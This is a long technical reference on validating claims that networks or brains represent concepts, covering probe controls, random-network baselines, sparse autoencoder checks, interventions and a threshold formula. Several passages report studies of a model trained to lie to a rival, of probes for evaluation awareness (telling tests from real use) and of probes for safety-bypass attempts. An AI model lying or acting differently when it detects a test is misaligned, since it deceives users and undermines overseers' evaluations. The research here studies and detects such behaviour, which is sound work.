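A stricter analysis of other language recordings found no alignment. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, relied mainly on three collections of recordings: Brain Treebank, Podcast ECoG and MEG-MASC. The controls included random features that matched the model's features in dimensionality or in similarity between neighbouring moments, and the model's own features shifted in time. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. But only 35 of 414 predictive comparisons had a positive raw score, so the analysis rarely predicted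 brain activity even before the controls were applied. It is therefore weak evidence about studies in which language models predict brain activity well.

A test that combines the strengths of both sides is still missing. It would use hours of natural stories per person, score predictions on whole held-out stories, and compare the language model against a joint baseline of position, word rate, sound, word frequency and static embeddings. Nastase names several public collections large enough for this. If a language model still explained substantial unique variance in that test, it probably added so little in the reanalysis because the recordings were small.

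## When does a probe show that a model represents a concept?

A high probe score is evidence that a model represents a concept only if probes and classifiers without access to such a representation score lower. Researchers use several of these controls, each of which rules out a different explanation for the score.

To test whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, a researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false and records the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token. A linear probe computes w · h + b, and a logistic function turns the result into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on new statements, commonly by accuracy or by AUROC, the probability that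 the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A probe can score well even if the model doesn't represent the concept, because the probe may have learned the task itself. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible probe with enough training data can learn any property of the input, even one the model never computes. The probe may also rely on a surface cue. If the true statements in a dataset happen to be longer than the false ones, a probe that detects only length will score well at telling them apart.

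### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in English sentences, choosing from 45 tags, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. They compared each probe with a control:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary one random tag. "Beach" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it appears.
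2. Train a probe of the same kind on the same activations to predict the random tags.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can get the random tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and made the probe much better at memorising. With ten hidden units instead of 1,000, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

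Selectivity also changed how ELMo's layers compared with an untrained network that processed the same word vectors:

| Source of activations | Linear probe's accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer was hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network. But it could memorise only 65% of the random tags, compared with 76% for the probe on the untrained network, so it probably relies less on recognising words and more on what ELMo computed from the context.

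Later work questioned the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a trained prompt as a probe. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations that preserve each word's identity contain all the information needed to predict its random tag, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated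 rule to reach its accuracy.

High selectivity also does not rule out that a probe relies on a surface cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in stating that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Suppose that every harmful request in a collection begins with "how to" and no harmless one does. A linear probe that detects this phrase would do perfectly on the real labels and poorly on random ones, so it would be highly selective even though it used no information about harm.

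A control can target a specific cue if the researcher knows what it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions depended on more than position.

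### Random embeddings and random networks

Researchers can also keep the real labels and randomise the activations. One method replaces each word's embedding with a random vector that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe trained on these vectors can learn only which words go with which labels. If a probe trained on the real activations does better, word identity alone does not explain its score.

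A randomly initialised network also combines the words in a sentence, in whatever way its architecture allows. So if a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, that shows that training contributed something.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a general test. Correcting for the number of voxels would have removed the dead salmon's false positives. The paper focuses more on findings that are far above chance, and so survive such a correction, but are no better than what the same method finds in a random network. Its examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output and can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Methods that search for a small circuit responsible for a behaviour, or that match a network to a high-level algorithm, have also produced explanations of random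 networks.

The proposed test applies the whole method to the trained network and to many randomised copies of it. It then computes a p-value as in a permutation test, with the randomised copies in place of the shuffles. The earlier sentiment probes on BERT failed this test at every layer, but part-of-speech probes passed only in the middle layers.

A third experiment tested whether a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, when it was given their names. The randomised copies kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers add. The embeddings alone already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better. In the final layers this slight difference was about 25 standard deviations, because the random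 copies varied so little. Training the later layers therefore had a real effect, but the embeddings already contained most of the geographical information that the probe could recover.

A probe can fail the test even when the information is present. As the paper points out, much information about parts of speech is available from the words themselves and survives random layers. Passing the test also doesn't show that the information is high-level, and the paper itself calls removing such artefacts a low bar. Training can improve how a network registers sentence length, punctuation or the layout of a question, just as it improves a vision network's edge filters. A probe that relies on any of these could outperform its counterpart on a random network without detecting the concept it is named after.

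### Sparse autoencoders on random models

Random models are also a useful control for sparse autoencoders, which look for concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates a layer's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j

Each feature has a direction d_j and a strength z_j, and most strengths are zero for any one token. To interpret a feature, researchers often have a language model describe the texts that activate it. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active.

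For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and the margin between them was close to zero. The margin was wider in the smallest model. Another control gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. Random networks therefore score well only if the same word always produces the same input.

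That dependence on words may explain the high scores. In random networks, many features responded to only one or a few tokens, and a feature that responds only to "beach" is easy to describe. In trained networks, but not random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This spread is a useful additional measure, but it does not measure abstraction, because features in the control with changing embeddings also had a wide spread.

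Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random. Their baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on three common tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Reading a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
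| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

The results show that high scores on these measures don't establish that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. But the most successful baseline was far from random. Its directions started at random and could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This allows a direction to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62. The single-feature score still matched that of the fully trained autoencoder at one setting, perhaps because almost any concept will correlate with some of the 73,728 features.

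Individual features also depend on the random seed used to initialize training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of an autoencoder's 131,000 features reappeared when they changed the seed.

### Classifiers that see only the input

The most direct test for low-level cues is to train a classifier on the input alone. For pictures, it can use pixels or Gabor features, as Henderson and colleagues' classifier did. For text, the simplest choice is a bag of words, which counts words and ignores their order. TF-IDF, a variant, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model computed anything beyond the words.

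The words in a text are nearly enough to detect some safety-relevant concepts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes for harmful requests with a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from single words and short word sequences. The naive Bayes classifier was usually more than 95% accurate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from TF-IDF alone for toxicity and attempts to bypass safety training. But for sentiment, probes transferred from one model to another did considerably better than TF-IDF. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applied the same control to probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

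In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) probed the activations just before a model began its answer. Some probes predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, and others predicted whether the answer would be correct. Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four classifiers based on the prompt. These used the prompt's words, its subject area, a label for the question's expected difficulty, and simple features such as length.

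| What the probe predicts | Margin over the input-only baseline |
|---|---|
| Harmful request | Mostly under 5 points of accuracy |
| Sycophantic answer, Gemma-3-12B | 0.01–0.03 AUROC |
| Sycophantic answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03–0.08 AUROC |
| Sentiment | 0.13 AUROC |
| Refusal or wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 points |
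| Correct answer, Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 points |
| Correct answer to trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 21–25 points |

The margins of 2.2 and 2.4 points are within the variation between test sets. Kazei also reports the best of 29 layers for Qwen3-1.7B but the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the probe even when there is no real difference. The margins of 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B are much too large to explain this way.

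A model may represent a concept even if a probe of its activations barely outperforms a low-level baseline. If the harmful requests in a collection use distinctive words, a representation of harm and a list of those words predict the same labels. Category labels and Gabor features overlap in a similar way, sharing most of the variance they explain. To distinguish the concept from the cue, the researcher needs harmful requests that lack those words and harmless requests that contain them.

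*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes beat a bag of words by 11.7 to 22.9 points, depending on the type of capability, and stronger text classifiers by about 17 points. This is better evidence than a similar margin on ordinary requests, because the usual word associations point to the wrong answer here.

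### When the cue and the concept come apart

Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On one collection, a probe for harm on Gemma-3-4B had classified 99.0% of the original requests correctly, but it labeled only 24.4% of the harmless versions as harmless. When Wang and colleagues also reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 82.7%. The probe had therefore relied largely on the wording pattern.

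The probe's training data contained no harmless requests with that pattern, so training did not discourage the probe from relying on it. Better training data might produce a probe that detects harm from the same activations. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this kind of remedy on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Standard training data contrast benchmark questions with casual user messages, so format and purpose coincide. Devbunova rewrote user messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on both formats for both purposes mislabelled only 7.2%.

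Another surface cue could explain the second result, even though it looks like evidence that the model represents a prompt's purpose. The casual test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues and the user messages from another, so the new probe may be detecting which collection a prompt came from. A text-only classifier trained on the same four groups would show how well wording alone distinguishes them.

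Two concepts can also coincide completely in a probe's training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies deception with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test. A truth probe was trained only on conversations with allies, where the true bit is also the answer the model should give. On conversations with rivals, the probe then had an AUROC of 0.006, as if the model had hidden the truth.

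With an ally, however, the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same. The probe may have learned the required answer, which is the opposite of the truth when the model talks to a rival. Its AUROC for the required answer is 0.994. A truth probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with about twice as many examples, scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable. But a program that counted the digits in the prompt would also score 1.000, so the margin over the input is zero. As Jayabahu acknowledges, the probe may read a retained copy of the prompt.

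In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, using unusual word order and translating them. They trained a new probe for each version, so a drop in performance could not come from a probe fitted to the original wording. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 before the changes and did worse as the text became less predictable to the model. Haller and colleagues conclude that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to the training data. Alternatively, the model may fail to extract the meaning of garbled text. It then could not represent whether a garbled statement is true, even if it represents truth well in statements whose meaning it does extract.

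### What interventions add

These controls test what a probe can read from a model, but not whether the model uses it. To test use, researchers change the activations along the probed direction and observe the output. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, the two common methods are:

- *Steering* adds some of the direction: h′ = h + αd.
- *Ablation* removes it: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d, where μ is the average activation.

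A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore compares steering with random changes of the same size.

Interventions can also show that a direction does less than its name suggests. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations along the refusal direction, every answer that would have been wrong began like a refusal, but only about a third became actual refusals. Making the model start with the same opening words, without changing its activations, produced refusals equally often. The direction affects how an answer begins, but the experiment gives no evidence that it represents a judgement about what the model knows.

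The best direction for reading a concept may also differ from the best one for changing the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and Σ the covariance of the activations within a class. A standard linear probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, which differ from Δμ because they also cancel noise. Suppose one unit carries the concept plus noise, and another carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, giving both weights of equal size. Steering along the probe therefore changes the second unit too, although the classes do not differ there. For refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found an angle of 63° between the probe and Δμ.

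Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a truth probe affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features that were in both groups flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features aligned only with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

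The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The weak effect of the others is more informative because it shows that a probe can give large weights to features that hardly affect the output. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. In a test with 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The features may therefore support the word "True" more than a judgement that a statement is true.

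A probe can detect a concept that the model does not use, because activations carry much of the input forward whether or not later layers use it. The concept can also be a by-product of another computation, such as an object's pose in a network that learned only to name objects. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present but does not affect the output.

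A model may use a concept even when ablating it doesn't change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input, but setting one unit to 1 when the input is 0 does. A researcher who only set units to 0, one at a time, would miss the influence of both.

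## How large an advantage should be required?

No single percentage works in every case. If the low-level baseline is imperfect, a semantic model can outperform it even in a system that responds only to low-level features. The semantic model's advantage is good evidence of high-level representation if it is larger than could arise in this way. That threshold depends on how much the baseline misses and how closely the semantic labels follow the low-level features. It can exceed 10% of the variance with a weak baseline and be well under 1% with a good baseline and suitable pictures.

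### Thresholds in other fields

Visual neuroscience and AI interpretability do not appear to have an agreed minimum advantage. Researchers usually test whether the advantage is statistically significant. *Local learning is all you need* (2026), for example, measures the variance in brain responses that one part of a network explains beyond another part, divides it by the noise ceiling, and tests whether the result differs between networks.

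Some studies use fixed cutoffs to exclude voxels whose responses are barely consistent across repetitions of the same stimulus. Lescroart and colleagues discarded voxels with a noise ceiling below 0.04, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a cutoff of 5%. These cutoffs don't set a minimum for how much a semantic model must add to a low-level baseline.

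*The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) discusses how much a new test must add to existing tests in predicting an outcome, such as a diagnosis. Hunsley and Meyer knew of no guidelines, so they suggested a semipartial correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 for the third predictor in a regression. Squaring that correlation gives the predictor's unique variance, about 2 to 4% of the variance in the outcome.

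Their reasoning starts from the typical correlation between a predictor and an outcome in the behavioural sciences, which is about 0.30. Two such predictors that hardly overlap give a combined correlation of 0.42. A third predictor usually overlaps with the first two, so raising the combined correlation to between 0.45 and 0.47 is a reasonable contribution. This benchmark reflects how large real effects in psychology tend to be, not how large a false effect could be, which is the main concern when edges and categories vary together.

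Economists have a threshold for judging whether better controls might shrink an estimated effect to zero. In *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, Oster (2016) considers regressions that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as schooling on wages, while controlling for other influences. Oster assumes that the missing controls are as strongly related to the treatment as the observed ones, and that including them would raise the explained variance to at most 1.3 times its current value. An effect that survives this adjustment counts as robust. Oster chose the factor of 1.3 because 90% of results from published randomised experiments survive it. About 45% of the non-randomised results do.

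Oster's factor of 1.3 has no clear justification outside economics, because the experiments behind it contain no information about how much a Gabor pyramid misses. If a regression explains 0.40 of the variance in a network unit's activation, the factor implies that complete controls would explain at most 0.52. But the unit has no noise, so low-level features could explain all of the remaining 0.60. The result also depends on which regression the researcher starts from. *Quantifying Sensitivity to Selection on Unobservables* (Frank, Lin and Maroulis, 2023) presents a method designed to avoid this dependence. A threshold for semantic claims also needs to account for the quality of the controls, as Oster's does.

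### Rules that ignore the quality of the baseline

The simplest rule is to accept any significant raw advantage. Suppose a unit responds only to a low-level signal, and the labels correlate with that signal at 0.6. The labels then explain 36% of the unit's variance, so they can outperform the baseline only if it explains less than that. Researchers can easily choose a baseline that weak, and even a large Gabor pyramid may score that low because it has many weights to estimate. The rule also rejects true claims, because the labels will never outperform a good baseline on a unit that responds mainly to edges and slightly to beaches.

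Accepting any significant unique variance avoids that mistake, because the labels only have to explain something the baseline doesn't. But they nearly always do when the baseline is imperfect. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, left a significant correlation of 0.33. This false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

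A larger sample makes false positives more frequent. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with correlations of 0.4 and 300 observations, the false-positive rate was 19%. With 30,000 observations it was 76%, even with correlations of only 0.2. Effect sizes can also be inflated, so reporting them doesn't solve the problem. In another case the true partial correlation was 0.01, but the average estimate was 0.22, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40.

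*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) acknowledges a related risk in its variance partitioning, which probably overestimates what rival models add because the predictors are correlated. That bias works against the study's conclusion that the rivals add very little. In a study claiming that labels add something, the same bias would favor the conclusion.

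A third option is to require a fixed share of the noise ceiling, such as 5%. This would exclude trivial effects, make noisy voxels comparable with noiseless units, and let researchers set the threshold before seeing the data. But 5% is too lenient when the baseline is weak, because a weak baseline can produce a false advantage twice that large. It can also be too strict when computations overlap. In the model of visual cortex in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), several computations overlap so much that their unique contributions add up to only 4 to 12% of the model's score, depending on the area. Few of them would meet the 5% threshold. A network can also rely on a feature that explains only about 5% of a layer's variance, as the comparison of easy and hard features showed.

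Dividing by the ceiling also becomes unreliable when the ceiling is very low. Lescroart and colleagues give the example of a ceiling of 0.0001, which turns a correlation of 0.07 into an impossible 7.

### How large a false advantage can be

A better rule is to require a larger advantage than an incomplete baseline could produce. The formula for that amount follows from the semipartial correlation, but it is this reference's own calculation, not a published standard.

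Suppose that the target depends only on a low-level signal, and that there are enough data to estimate every weight accurately. Three correlations then determine the result:

- The labels' prediction correlates with the signal, and so with the target, at ρ.
- The baseline captures a fraction r of the signal's variance, so it correlates with the target at √r.
- The baseline's error has nothing to do with the labels, so the baseline and the labels correlate at ρ√r.

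The unique variance of the labels is

(correlation of labels with target − correlation of baseline with target × correlation of labels with baseline)² / (1 − correlation of labels with baseline²)

Inserting the three correlations gives (ρ − √r · ρ√r)² / (1 − rρ²), which simplifies to

false unique variance = ρ²(1 − r)² / (1 − rρ²)

With several labels, ρ² is the share of the signal's variance that they predict together. The table gives the result as a percentage of the target's variance.

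| Share of the signal the baseline captures (r) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 23.5% |

The formula squares the share of the signal that the baseline misses, so the false advantage can be nearly four times as large when the baseline misses 20% as when it misses 10%. A target that doesn't respond to any semantic content can therefore exceed Hunsley and Meyer's benchmark of 2 to 4%, even when the baseline captures 70% of the signal.

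Noise in the target reduces the false advantage in proportion. An advantage of 4.3% in a noiseless network unit becomes 1.1% of the total variance when the noise ceiling is 0.25, so researchers should divide the unique variance by the ceiling before comparing it with the table. The false advantage also shrinks if the low-level signal drives only part of a unit's activity. If it drives half, the 4.3% falls to 2.2%.

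The formula can also be solved for r. For a measured unique share u, the baseline would have to capture no more than

r* = 1 − u/2 − √(u²/4 + u(1 − ρ²)/ρ²)

of the signal for the whole share to be false. If the labels add 5% and ρ is 0.6, r* is about 68%. If ρ is 0.3 it is only 26%, and if ρ is 0.8 it is 81%. A researcher who can show that the baseline captures clearly more than r* has ruled out this explanation.

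Other fields have similar methods. *Sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, 2024) describes software that computes how strong unobserved confounders would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend varying the assumed reliability of the measurements to find where a result fails. In one example, two questionnaires measured agreeableness, and each appeared to predict illegal drug use even after controlling for the other. That result held only if both questionnaires had a reliability of at least 0.92, but their estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

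The formula's weakest assumption is that the baseline's error is unrelated to the labels. For example, labels may follow colour, which a greyscale pyramid misses, much more closely than they follow edges. In the extreme case, the labels predict everything the baseline misses, and with r at 70%, the false advantage could be 30% of the variance instead of 4.3%. Passing the formula's threshold is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the baseline must also include any property the labels are likely to follow.

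### Estimating ρ and r

The model scores give estimates of both quantities. If the target depends only on low-level features, the labels' explained variance divided by the noise ceiling is ρ², and the baseline's explained variance divided by the ceiling is r. This assumes that everything the baseline fails to explain is low-level signal it missed. If part of the target depends on something other than low-level features, the actual false advantage is smaller than estimated, so the estimate is conservative in that respect.

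Fitting the labels to the baseline's predictions of the target gives a second estimate of ρ. The fit's explained variance is rρ², so dividing it by r gives ρ². Using the larger estimate is more cautious.

The average correlation between single features would be a poor substitute, because the features that drove the scene areas correlated more strongly than average. In Lescroart and colleagues' photographs, the average was 0.11, which would imply a false advantage of only 0.3% with r at 50%. The correlation between "sky" and fine horizontal detail was 0.27, which would imply a false advantage of 1.9%, and several labels together could predict the relevant signal better than "sky" does alone.

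Psychologists can often estimate a questionnaire's reliability from the agreement between its items, but this doesn't work for Gabor features, because two greyscale pyramids may agree almost perfectly and both miss colour. The practical alternative is to add colour, texture statistics and an untrained copy of the network to the baseline one at a time, until the variance that only the labels explain stops falling.

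Whether the labels' unique variance has stopped falling depends on how much each step improves the baseline. Oster illustrates this with a case where schooling has no effect on wages but both depend on ability, which has two components. Controlling for the component that varies little leaves the false effect of schooling almost unchanged, because that component explains little of the difference in wages. Similarly, a steady unique variance means little if the new features raise the baseline's score by only 0.01. By the formula, raising r from 50% to 70% in a purely low-level unit with ρ at 0.6 should reduce the labels' unique variance from 11% to 4.3%. If it stays near 11%, the kind of gap the formula describes does not explain it.

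Adding features to a baseline can also fail for technical reasons. *Interpretable weight-space programming* combined seven baselines, with a total of 18,386 features, under a single penalty. The combined baseline predicted high-level visual areas less well when the researchers did not first rescale the seven sets to equal weight. If the joint baseline scores too low, more is left for the labels to explain.

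The same calculation applies to language models. In the larger experiment that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed, GPT2-XL added 0.0051 to the variance that the simple features explained. If the noise ceiling were 0.05, an incomplete baseline could produce a gain of about 0.010, or more with a higher ceiling. This estimate is rough because the scores are averages over many voxels, but it suggests that the 0.0051 could come from simple properties that the baseline measured badly. The gain is therefore weak evidence that GPT2-XL and the brain share anything more complex.

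### Pictures that separate categories from edges

Reducing ρ lowers the required margin. With r at 70%, halving ρ from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the false advantage from 4.3% to 0.9%. Achieving the same reduction by improving the baseline would mean raising r to about 87%, which may require features that nobody has identified. Separating the features also makes a real semantic response easier to detect, because less of its effect ends up in the shared variance.

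Shafer-Skelton and colleagues used a search procedure that could also separate category labels from Gabor features. They started with 300 photographs and replaced each one with whichever of 1,000 random candidates most reduced the correlation between their two surface models' dissimilarity matrices. The candidates came from a collection with 679,000 camera positions. For encoding models, the search should instead minimise how well the labels predict the baseline's output, because two dissimilarity matrices can be uncorrelated even when some of the features behind them are correlated.

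A selected set can also contain correlations that are accidents of sampling. In Lescroart and colleagues' photographs, the label for fruit and vegetables correlated at 0.39 with the nearest distance range, because 32 of the 62 photographs with that label were extreme close-ups. They suspect this correlation is spurious, since fruit is rarely less than two feet from one's face. A network tested on such pictures might seem to represent fruit when it only responds to the coarse patterns that close-ups produce.

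Selecting photographs that lack the usual correlations separates the labels only from properties that the researcher has measured. The selected photographs may also be odd ones, such as beaches with no visible horizon, and a network may treat them differently from ordinary photographs. Researchers should therefore report results for both the selected set and an ordinary one. Using both sets is much easier with networks than with people, because a network can process millions of candidate pictures.

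### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a scene classifier represents scene categories such as "beach" and "kitchen". The numbers below are invented. For simplicity, every unit in the layer has the same scores, the noise ceiling is 1, and there are enough training pictures that the number of features doesn't matter. The labels alone explain 0.30 of the variance.

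The researcher adds one set of features at a time to the baseline. The last column shows the result of the formula when ρ² is 0.30 and r is the baseline's score.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Joint score with labels | Labels' unique variance | Possible false advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| plus Gabor pyramid | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| plus colour | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
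| plus texture statistics | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| plus untrained copy | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The raw advantage is 0.20 over pixels and −0.15 once the baseline includes the Gabor pyramid, so a rule based on raw advantage would lead to opposite conclusions for the two baselines. With thousands of test pictures, the unique variance would be significant in every row, so under a rule based on significance, the comparison with pixels would be enough to accept the claim.

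The unique variance also exceeds the possible false advantage in every row, but the formula has limits. In the Gabor row, the labels added 0.17, well above 0.10, yet adding colour removed almost half of that gain because the labels followed colour more closely than the formula assumes.

The labels add 0.06 to the full baseline, but that baseline may still be incomplete, which could account for 0.03 of the gain. If the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.055 to 0.065, sampling error is not a serious concern. For incompleteness to explain the whole 0.06, the baseline would have to capture less than about 59% of the signal. If the layer responded only to low-level features, this baseline would capture 70%.

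The remaining risk is that the baseline still omits a property like colour. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) describes how researchers judge such risks by comparing the missing variable with observed ones. Colour reduced the unique variance by 0.08 and texture by 0.03, so one missing property would need an effect nearly as large as colour's to remove the last 0.06. That seems unlikely after so many additions, but the table alone can't rule it out. Adding the untrained copy didn't reduce the unique variance, but this is weak evidence against such a property because the copy raised the baseline's score by only 0.02.

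The researcher therefore selects photographs in which the labels barely correlate with the baseline's predictions. On these, the baseline explains 0.63 of the variance, the labels 0.09, and both together 0.72. The labels' unique variance is now 0.09, and the possible false advantage is only 0.013. If the layer had responded only to the measured low-level features, the unique variance would have fallen close to zero.

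The layer responds to scene categories, or to something that follows them closely, in addition to the edges, colours and textures in the baseline. But the low-level features explain seven times as much variance on the selected photographs, so it would be wrong to conclude that the layer mainly represents categories. Neither model explains the remaining 0.28.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

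A larger advantage does not turn evidence for one kind of claim into evidence for another. The four common claims need different tests.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Required advantage over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic information is present | Labels predict activity for new stimuli better than shuffled labels do | None |
| The response exceeds low-level features | Labels add unique variance to an enriched baseline | More than the possible false advantage, for the whole confidence interval |
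| The response tolerates low-level change | It persists when edges, colours or wording change and the category stays the same | No advantage can replace this test |
| The system uses the information | Changing the activity changes the output in the way the category predicts | No advantage can replace this test |

A claim that a response reflects more than low-level features requires a margin over the baseline. It is easier to show that information is present, but this reveals little about the system, since category labels predict responses even in V1. The formula applies to explained variance, so it doesn't give a margin for a probe's accuracy or for a similarity score. The reasoning still holds for probes, because a bag-of-words classifier is also an incomplete baseline. A probe that beats it by two points may only have picked up cues that word counts miss.

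Testing tolerance requires new stimuli. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues describe an early experiment on PPA in which researchers cut photographs of empty rooms into separate surfaces. When the pieces were arranged so that they still looked like a room, PPA responded about as strongly as it did to the intact rooms. When the researchers rearranged the same pieces so they no longer formed a space, the response dropped significantly. Many of the edges were the same in both versions, so the experiment is good evidence that the arrangement of surfaces matters, although moving the pieces also moved their edges.

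Researchers can compute the change most likely to disrupt a network's response. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applied such changes to images and measured how sensitive various brain models were to them. This sensitivity distinguished between high-scoring models better than their predictive accuracy did. If a barely visible change can switch off a beach unit, the unit is not tolerant in this sense, no matter how much of its variance the label "beach" explains.

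Evidence that a network uses a category comes from interventions, such as the ablation and steering experiments on probes. A network can pass such a test even if the category explains too little variance to beat the low-level baseline by the required margin.
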